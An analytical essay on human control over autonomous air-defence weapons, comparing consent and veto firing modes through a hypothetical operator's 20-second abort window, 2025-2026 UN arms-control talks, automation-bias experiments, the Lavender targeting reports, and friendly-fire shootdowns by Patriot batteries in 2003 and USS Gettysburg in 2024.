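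Even Sharkey discusses guns like Phalanx separately. They respond so quickly that, once they are on, an operator can do little except switch them off. Sharkey thinks they can stay within the law only if they operate from a fixed position on land or on a ship, for short periods and in uncluttered surroundings. They must also be defending against direct attacks by military objects, with someone always watching and ready to shut them down. He thinks even these conditions may not be enough.

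Incoming fire matters because waiting for approval is then clearly dangerous. The target's purpose is also harder to mistake, since a shell heading for the base is already part of an attack. A parked vehicle may be hostile too, but an operator can usually take another minute to find out.

Restricting the weapon to objects doesn't fully protect people. At the September talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Other objects count as military targets only because of how someone is using them or where they are, so they may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. But a fighter aircraft is military by nature and still has a person inside. ARI's exemption for incoming munitions is narrower, but it wouldn't protect the pilot at B's battery either, because the software has classed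 the aircraft as a munition. A commander who relies on such a restriction needs to ask what the software could mistake for a permitted target, and whether anything like that is nearby.

The conditions also conflict, because faster incoming fire strengthens the case for exception mode but leaves less time to abort. A Trophy operator can switch the system off but can't assess individual shots. Defenders who insist on a working abort must either exclude the fastest weapons or accept an abort that stops only later shots. Accepting that limit seems reasonable when the target is a rocket a few metres away and nobody is flying nearby. It is much harder to defend at an airfield, where the first mistaken shot could kill a friendly pilot.

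B's battery meets some of these conditions. B has a working abort and 20 seconds to use it, and the base expects missile attacks. But friendly aircraft are flying within range, so even a defender of exception mode might have wanted that mode switched off.

### What states have agreed

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, known as the GGE on LAWS, has drafted possible rules.

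The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but did not require anyone to approve each strike. Under the draft, states should instead limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and use the weapons only against military objects. They should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself, so a weapon with a self-destruct timer but no abort button could have satisfied that clause.

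On 1 September 2026, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the provisions on human control, including the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Delegates were also considering a proposal that people should be able to put their judgement into effect for as long as the system was operating. This would have come close to requiring a working abort, but it would not have required approval of each strike. Singapore objected that the proposal implied constant human control, which seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy.

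Other delegations in the United Nations transcript also took positions compatible with exception mode. Canada said that control could be direct or indirect, and exercised before or during an attack. Israel said that people might exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits or the decision to activate it. Even the ICRC, which wants binding rules, said that the law of war does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, as long as people control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. On all these accounts, a commander who chose the time, place and targets carefully could have exercised the necessary judgement before B's countdown began.

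The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after late changes. The United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, specifies that the review would have come before a strike. The requirement would have made a person look at the targets, but it is weaker than Article 36's, because someone could review a list of targets in the morning and leave the weapon to attack them by default in the afternoon.

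The adopted report requires control and human judgement, as the group's chair told a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Turkey had joined the consensus on the understanding that the text did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript.

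The rules in the report cover a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by its human operator, as quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The chair stressed that a system's capabilities are what matter. A battery with both modes might therefore count as an autonomous weapon even in consent mode, much as it does under the Pentagon's approval rules.

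In November, the treaty's parties met in Geneva to decide whether to turn this work into binding law. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been weakened to "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

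According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it binds them. A rule requiring approval for every strike would need Russia's agreement, but Russia told the September meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

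## Can an operator use the time to abort?

All four views of Operator B depend on whether B had a real chance to abort. If not, B can hardly be as blameworthy as Operator A, and the commander who switched on exception mode was relying on a safeguard that didn't work. Psychologists have studied parts of this question, mostly with simulated drones.

### Hostile, friendly or undecided

When the software reports a track, an operator may judge it hostile, judge it friendly, or still be undecided when time runs out. These outcomes have probabilities h, f and u, which sum to 1. The default matters only when the operator is undecided, so consent mode fires at a friendly aircraft with probability h, and exception mode with probability h + u. A real threat gets through with probability f + u in consent mode and f in exception mode.

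The willing B counts towards h. The undecided and inattentive Bs both count towards u, because it makes no difference to the pilot whether B was deliberating or not paying attention.

As a made-up example, suppose the software announces 100 friendly aircraft and 100 real threats, all labelled "missile". For the friendly aircraft, h is 0.10 and f is 0.70. For the threats, h is 0.75 and f is 0.05. In both groups, u is 0.20.

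| Mode | Friendly aircraft fired at | Real threats that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 10 | 25 |
| Exception | 30 | 5 |

Exception mode fires at 20 more friendly aircraft and stops 20 more threats than consent mode, entirely because of u. If operators always decided in time, the two modes would give the same results.

The crew's speed doesn't change which mode is better as long as u is the same for both kinds of track, but u may differ. A crew takes longer to make sense of a track labeled "missile" with a low airspeed than of a missile that looks like one. If u were 0.35 for the friendly aircraft and f were 0.55, exception mode would fire at 45 of them, 35 more than consent mode, and would still stop only 20 more threats.

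The model also assumes that h, f and u are the same in both modes. But operators may watch less closely in exception mode, because most shots are supposed to go ahead without them. If this left them undecided about 20 of the 70 friendly aircraft they would otherwise have recognised, exception mode would fire at 50 friendly aircraft instead of 30. In consent mode, operators may be tempted to approve shots they are undecided about, because the console is waiting for an answer. If they approved all 20 undecided cases, consent mode would lose its advantage and fire at 30 friendly aircraft, as many as exception mode does in the table.

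### Experiments that compare the modes

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, consent and exception modes in a simulation where one person supervised up to four drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent mode gave the best performance and situational awareness. A follow-up study two years later found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell add that these studies applied a single level of automation to every task, from flying the drones to managing their payloads, so it is hard to tell which automation helped or hurt.

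Their own experiment kept the flying and navigation the same and varied only how much the computer helped manage the mission. Twelve people, three at each of four levels of automation, supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Now and then, a chat message removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked it. This is quite close to B's task, because the computer was about to fire at the wrong thing and the evidence was elsewhere on the screens.

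Participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Each person had about three chances to make this mistake in a busy session and two in a quiet one, so the error rates were roughly 19 per cent and 4 per cent.

Cummings and Mitchell think that the people in exception mode were complacent, and doubt that this mode is suitable for releasing weapons. Their evidence is thin, because the number of wrong targets destroyed did not differ significantly between the levels of automation, and each level had only three people. The group with the least help from the computer, who fired every weapon themselves, also destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups in between, which complacency about automatic firing can't explain. The evidence that a heavy workload causes mistakes is much stronger.

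The experiment is even weaker evidence about consent mode. People using the level that Cummings and Mitchell consider closest to it scored worst in the busy sessions, but that level's software recommended schedule changes instead of asking for approval to fire. They did badly mainly because they kept asking for more time to reach their targets, which added to their work.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison. Forty-one people each flew four simulated reconnaissance missions, one at each level of automation. Four drones photographed soldiers, and each soldier had to be classified as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the consent condition, the software selected an answer and the participant had to confirm or change it. In the veto condition, the software submitted its answer itself, and the participant could go back and correct it. In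 each mission, the software mislabelled two of the 24 targets it found.

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 89.1 per cent with consent and 88.5 per cent with veto, but participants left more mislabelled targets uncorrected in the veto condition than in any other. The overall score barely reflects this difference because the software labelled 22 of the 24 targets correctly, so someone who never checked its answers would still score fairly well. The pilot in front of B's battery is also a mislabelled target, so the number of errors that operators catch is much more relevant to B's case than overall accuracy.

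This is the best direct evidence that the mode itself changes how well people catch errors, but it has limits. Nobody was firing anything, each mission lasted only five minutes, and the veto condition was actually level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts first and tells the human afterwards. People may check more carefully when a label is about to trigger a missile launch, but they would also have less time.

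The US Air Force's research laboratory found similar complacency when people supervised software that planned routes for drones. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report that participants with more automation missed a routing error that followed a run of reliable trials. The software's reliability had less effect on participants who had less automation and were more involved in the task.

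Ruff and Calhoun also found signs of mode errors, in which people acted on a false belief about how the automation was set. Participants did better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Mode errors could be very dangerous at a battery with both firing modes. An operator who wrongly believes the weapon is in consent mode will think doing nothing is the cautious choice, but in exception mode the weapon fires unless the operator stops it.

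In another of the laboratory's experiments, participants could choose the level of automation for an image-analysis task. Highly extraverted people chose the level at which the computer acted unless they vetoed it, and less extraverted people chose the one at which it acted only with their consent. If that carried over to weapons and a commander let each operator pick the mode, whether a strike went ahead without a response would depend on the operator's personality.

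### How people approve mistakes

Requiring consent doesn't ensure that people notice what they are consenting to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts and so didn't stop the automation, especially when short of time.

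The pilots did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting what it will do next. The pilots were professionals using a type of aircraft they knew, so inexperience doesn't explain much. The study didn't include an exception mode, so it can't show which mode is worse, but it shows that h can be high for errors that a person had the authority to stop.

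People also fail to respond. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours in consent mode. In one task, software marked the tanks it classified as enemy in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. Participants had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation before it expired, the same time B has to abort.

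The researchers measured neglect, the share of images that participants never opened before time ran out. Neglect is close to u, but it leaves out cases where someone opened an image and couldn't decide. It rose after 45 minutes, and it made no difference whether the software was right 60 or 87 per cent of the time. The work was light, with about two events a minute across all the tasks. In an earlier, much busier version of the simulation, overload had also increased neglect. So u can rise because an operator has too little to do, as well as too much. In exception mode, the neglected strikes would have gone ahead.

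Accuracy on the tank task also fell during the session, but it recovered in the last 15 minutes, when participants could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. Wohleber et al. attribute the recovery to motivation. This suggests that at least some of the mistakes came from people who could have done better by trying harder, so an inquiry assigning blame shouldn't assume that a tired operator couldn't have noticed the airspeed.

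Participants agreed with the software's strike recommendations less often as time passed, even when it was fairly reliable. Wohleber et al. had expected tired participants to rely on it more. They suggest that assessing the software's advice had become another task for participants to drop. Long watches can therefore cause problems other than automation bias.

Military training may help operators use the time to abort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public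 did. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, which made no significant difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the cadets' better judgement. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take the computer's advice. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the computer's, whereas B sees "missile" first. Hiding the label until the operator had looked at the airspeed might help the operator catch more errors, though it would use up some of the 20 seconds.

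Another possible remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment, tested an aid called Caskade that recommended manoeuvring left or right. Participants followed its advice on 75.3 per cent of trials when it was correct and 56.6 per cent when it was wrong, so they did notice some of its errors. Those who had a more transparent version followed wrong advice slightly more often than the others, though the difference was not significant.

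### Twenty seconds, one track and three

To abort within a 20-second window, B must at least notice the announcement, read the display, check whether the evidence fits the label, and press the button. Suppose that noticing takes 3 seconds, reading 4, checking 8 and pressing the button 2. These times are invented, and a real crew might be faster or slower. B would need 17 of the 20 seconds. A five-second minimum, like the one Viteznik proposes, would run out while B was still reading.

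Each step can go wrong. If B is working at a second console and takes 7 seconds to notice the announcement, B will finish one second too late. If the airspeed is on another screen, reading it takes longer. An operator who doesn't check is reacting rather than judging, but checking is the easiest step to cut when time is short. The operator could save 8 seconds by trusting the label, and would usually be right to do so.

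Now suppose the battery announces three tracks at the same moment, each with its own 20-second countdown, and one of them is the friendly aircraft. B notices all three after 3 seconds, then needs 14 seconds to read, check and act on each one. B finishes the first track at 17 seconds and has 3 seconds left, which isn't enough even to read the second. B would need 45 seconds to deal with all three.

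If B picks the first track at random, even an operator who never misjudges a track would save the friendly pilot only a third of the time. The default applies to the other two tracks, so in exception mode the battery fires at both. Spacing the announcements 10 seconds apart wouldn't quite solve the problem, because B would finish the first track at 17 seconds and the second at 31, one second after its deadline, even if noticing the second track took no extra time.

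B could skim instead. B would finish reading all three displays at 15 seconds, leaving time to press "abort" for one that looks odd but not to check it properly. Skimming works if the low airspeed stands out at a glance, which depends largely on the designer. B would also call off some shots at real missiles that merely look strange. At four seconds a track, B could do little more than read every label.

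The calculation is probably too generous, because switching between tasks takes time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how many drones one person can control, allowing for the time people need to reorient themselves, the queue when several drones need attention, and the delay before an operator notices that something needs doing. Including these delays cut the predicted number by up to 67 per cent. A highly automated exception mode should shorten the queue, since the computer handles most of the tasks, but the delay in noticing alone still cut the prediction by 36 per cent.

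Interviews and experiments with experienced operators support the same conclusion. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concludes that one such operator can monitor the system health of up to 15 drones but can control the missions and payloads of no more than three. Judging whether to fire is more like controlling a payload than monitoring system health, so a console's ability to display 15 tracks is no evidence that its operator can judge 15 shots.

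Overloaded people often cope by ignoring part of the job. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with the cancelled targets, one participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, missed six targets and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes. Ignoring some of the drones worked better there. At B's battery, though, ignoring a track leaves the decision to the software, so the same strategy could kill the pilot.

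This gives some support to Santoro's claim that last-moment overrides are unreliable, at least when several tracks arrive together. It doesn't show that an override is useless when one track arrives and the operator is alert.

### The Lavender approvals

Approval can also be a formality when there is no countdown. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. An intelligence source in his article, which Longreads (2024) excerpted, said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

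Fortune (2024) reported the sources' claims that the list had at one point included as many as 37,000 people, and that intelligence staff knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. If that accuracy applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking their sex would have removed the women, but not the men whom the software had wrongly marked. In the model, h was close to 1 and u was close to zero for such a man, so consent mode protected him no better than exception mode would have.

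Unlike an air-defence crew, who can blame a missile's speed for a hurried decision, these officers were choosing people to attack, and the reports describe no incoming missile that gave them only 20 seconds. One officer who spoke to the Guardian, in a report carried by SpaceWar, described doing dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each and having "zero added value as a human". Fifty such approvals would take about 17 minutes. A longer deadline would not have helped someone who was already free to take longer. According to Abraham, the army had given officers sweeping permission to adopt the lists without requiring them to check why the software had chosen a person. Such orders can make approval a formality, and the commanders who issue them share responsibility for the strikes that follow.

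The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. A spokesman, also quoted by SpaceWar, said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and focuses on how much vetting followed the software's initial screening. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

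Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. But a rule that analysts must check each target doesn't show that they did. The testimony is best read as evidence of how consent can fail, not as an established account of how every strike in Gaza was approved. If it is accurate for even some of the officers, those officers used no more judgement in approving strikes than an inattentive B uses in staying silent, and a log of their approvals would greatly overstate their involvement.

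### How to measure control

An armed force could test a veto window directly during long training watches. Instructors would insert simulated tracks without warning the crew. The software would label all of them as missiles, but some would be friendly aircraft. The instructors would record how often operators aborted each kind of shot in time, then subtract the abort rate for missiles from the abort rate for friendly aircraft.

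The subtraction matters because an operator who aborts every shot saves every friendly pilot without distinguishing friendly aircraft from threats. That operator scores zero, as does one who never aborts. The invented crew in the table aborted 70 per cent of the shots at friendly aircraft and 5 per cent of the shots at threats, so it scored 65 points. The people using Caskade scored about 19, since they rejected 43.4 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 24.7 per cent of its right ones.

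The friendly aircraft would have to be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that met a mislabelled aircraft every ten minutes would soon learn to look for them, and would do better than a crew on a real watch. But rarity makes the test slow. If operators aborted 14 of 20 shots at friendly aircraft, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent. With 140 of 200, the range would narrow to 63 to 76 per cent, but at one such aircraft per watch this would take 200 watches.

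Instructors should repeat the test with different windows, with one track and with three, and early and late in a watch. They should also run the same tracks in consent mode, which would show whether the mode itself changes h, f or u. If the score is nearly as high with a 20-second window as with a 60-second one, lack of time is not the main problem. If the score is near zero with three tracks, the window gives no useful control in a mass attack, even if it does with one track. How high the score needs to be is partly a moral question, because it depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby and what the missiles would hit.

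After a shootdown, investigators could use a similar test to judge B. They would give B's display to other trained operators who had been on watch for the same number of hours, with the same 20 seconds and second console, and without telling them that the track came from an accident. If 90 out of 100 aborted, B had a real chance to save the pilot and would need a good explanation for not taking it. If only 10 did, B's failure would be what anyone should have expected from a competent operator.

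## Friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot and Aegis crews

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition jets and killed three men. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Each time, the crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile, as the operators do in the two-battery example.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

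Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery fired, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. They had about one minute to decide. Viteznik, comparing the case with the proposed five-second minimum, says the operator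 had less than ten seconds. The one-minute and ten-second figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

The ministry does not say which mode the battery was in, but a crew that decides whether to engage and then launches is probably in consent mode. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

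Most of the faults the inquiry found were outside the crew's control. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit may have given no warning of this. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted identification codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

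The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In consent mode, both men would therefore probably have survived if the crew had been undecided. In exception mode, they would have survived the crew's indecision only if the software had reclassified the aircraft before the countdown ended.

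The British government told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that "no single cause was to blame" (Hansard, 2004). A press report in the AI Incident Database described the crew as inexperienced, but the ministry said they were fully trained. The inquiry criticised the rules, the training and the software's criteria, but did not find that anyone in the crew had acted wrongly.

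### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

Shortly after the Tornado's loss, UPI reported, a British group captain said the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement and promised his crews there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying back from a mission near Karbala in central Iraq, alongside his squadron commander. He radioed that he could see two missiles launching, and was killed six seconds later.

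US Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how anyone had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

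The agreement between the batteries may have been much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose the software mislabels one friendly jet in 100. If two batteries err independently, both will mislabel the same jet only once in 10,000 times. But if whatever misleads one always misleads the other, both will be wrong once in 100 times, and the second report adds nothing. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record in the 1991 Gulf War, suggested one way this could happen. Batteries placed close together might have picked up each other's radar signals and generated false targets. Postol had no official confirmation of this.

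Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, had already given a different account of the launch. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the Patriot battalion but left before the shootdown, and relied on unnamed sources for what happened. They said that the front-line battery, Echo, saw what looked convincingly like a ballistic missile heading for its own position. An officer in the command centre ordered Echo to set its launchers to "operate", which started a sequence leading to an automated launch. The crew could have opened a tab showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check.

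Other accounts differ too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes an operator firing the missiles, while Scharre's *Army of None* puts the battery in automatic mode. UPI speculated in April 2003 that it had been in automatic mode with nobody at the controls, based partly on another incident in which a Patriot crew had reportedly taken cover from artillery and left their battery in automatic mode before its radar locked on to an American F-16. An empty cabin does not fit Central Command's account or Riggs's.

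Much depends on what the officer in the command centre ordered. If the officer ordered a launch, as Central Command said, a person approved the shot, and the case is close to consent mode. If the order was only to ready the launchers, it changed the default, because the battery could not fire before the order but afterwards would fire unless someone stopped it, and the time for a veto was too short to open a tab. An officer who knew this effectively approved the shot. But if the officer thought the order was only a preparation, that was a mode error like those in Ruff and Calhoun's experiments, and perhaps nobody decided to fire.

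The two accounts might describe the same order, if Central Command shortened "ready the launchers" to "launch". Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. Central Command's account rests on a full investigation, but Riggs's explains more about how the missiles launched so quickly. The public evidence does not establish the firing mode or whether anyone in Echo's cabin had a real chance to abort. Patriot operators can order a missile to destroy itself in flight, but White's radio call suggests that Echo's crew had only seconds to do so.

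Riggs's sources also described a crew that caught the same kind of mistake. At Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, the display began showing the squadron commander's jet as a missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo, and they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and took no action. Whatever setting Echo had used the day before, the battery now would not fire unless its officers acted.

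### Who answered for the 2003 shootdowns

Central Command decided that White's death warranted no disciplinary action. His father, Dennis White, who had flown for the Air Force in Vietnam, did not want any. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he told The Washington Post, adding that he knew what the pressures of combat could do.

He was less forgiving of the Army as an institution. He told Riggs that the Army should have warned pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. He also worried that low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical problems, which would put them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

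The Army had plenty of warning. Before the invasion, a Patriot battery in Jordan had reported false missile tracks, and an internal Army review later concluded that sharing this with other units could have reduced the problem. Riggs was present in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were watching a supposed missile that was actually a Navy F/A-18. After that episode, and certainly after the Tornado, commanders who relied on the software's labels could not claim that they had not been warned, although it is harder to establish how much any particular commander knew.

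White's widow sued Raytheon in 2007, arguing that the company was liable for his death. Raytheon's spokesman had earlier emphasised problems with combat identification and situational awareness, which he said went beyond Patriot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the company has described the system as having "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop" override. This is exception mode, despite the phrase "in the loop".

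The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriot had faced only about nine missiles in the campaign. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, and two of them, nearly one in five, brought down allied aircraft. In the invented war with 1,000 tracks, the rate was about two in 982, so the case for firing by default was far weaker in Iraq. Eleven launches are too few for a reliable rate, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a track labelled "missile" was almost always a missile.

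The board's description of the general protocol supports the view that Echo was in automatic mode, but doesn't prove how the battery was set that night. According to SpaceNews's summary, the board found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The board also found that the identification systems had performed very poorly and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the problem behind the shootdowns "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. *Machine Failing (2024)* uses the same shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

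John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with 35 years' experience of Patriot, puts more weight on training. He wrote in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This applies even when the crew must approve each shot. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and the authority to hold fire, but the Army had taught them to trust the system's label for the target. If Hawley is right, moving a battery from exception mode to consent mode does little good without better training.

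The board recommended giving operators more control, through changes to software, displays and training. The Army said it was changing hardware and software and updating its tactics and procedures, but gave few details. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that it would always warn its crew if the transponder failed. In 2004, the ministry said it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

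A simpler change would be to delay firing. UPI described a simulation from the 1990s in which Patriot crews waited 60 seconds after acquiring a target before firing. This cut the likelihood of friendly fire by 86 per cent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. However, the simulation concerned aircraft. A crew cannot wait 60 seconds if it believes a ballistic missile is about to hit it, as Echo's crew apparently did.

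### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was directing air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking with drones and missiles. The ship mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one missile at each within about a minute. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

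The Navy's investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain for the decision to engage, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their conclusion that the decision was wrong given all the information available to the captain. The Navy's heavily redacted findings do not show which Aegis setting the ship was using, but they show that the captain approved the engagement, which makes the case much closer to Operator A's than to Operator B's.

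Higher up the chain of command, the arrangement was more like exception mode. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the admiral in charge of a strike group exercises "command by negation". Subordinates act on their own authority, and either the admiral or a designated battle watch captain can overrule them. If neither does, the shot goes ahead, as it would in exception mode, although here the veto is over a person instead of a machine.

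The investigators found fault at both levels. They thought the admiral should have stepped in to stop the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that at 11:25 p.m. Zulu time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile had been. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes.

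The ship had fired both missiles by 11:26, so most of the five-minute delay came too late to prevent either launch. Anyone trying to stop the second shot had at most a minute. The delay could still have mattered, because the Gettysburg was also tracking a third friendly jet, though it did not fire at it.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators blamed the ship's captain most heavily. He might have deserved most of the blame even if approving a wrongful strike and failing to stop one were morally equivalent, because he had longer to assess the tracks, and the investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the ship's problems with equipment and training beforehand.

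People lower down also missed chances. Eyer, who wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on informants, says that one operator on the ship had received a friendly transponder response from the jet. Another had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer system. Somebody on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) broadly agrees, listing a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes.

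These people had information that could have stopped the shot, but in most cases they lacked Operator B's abort button and had to persuade somebody else. The operator whose report didn't get through had done something that would normally have helped. That seems a good deal less blameworthy than staying silent, even though the captain heard nothing in either case.

Designers and suppliers also played a part. Eyer says the Navy delivered software with faults it had not disclosed to the ship, and that these faults delayed three kinds of message that could have identified the jet. Navy officials later told reporters that the fault affecting transponder identification existed across the fleet. The sailors on watch did not know their identification system was failing. If designers are judged by what they knew and chose, anyone who knew about a serious fault and did not tell the crew bears serious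 blame, though the public findings do not identify such a person.

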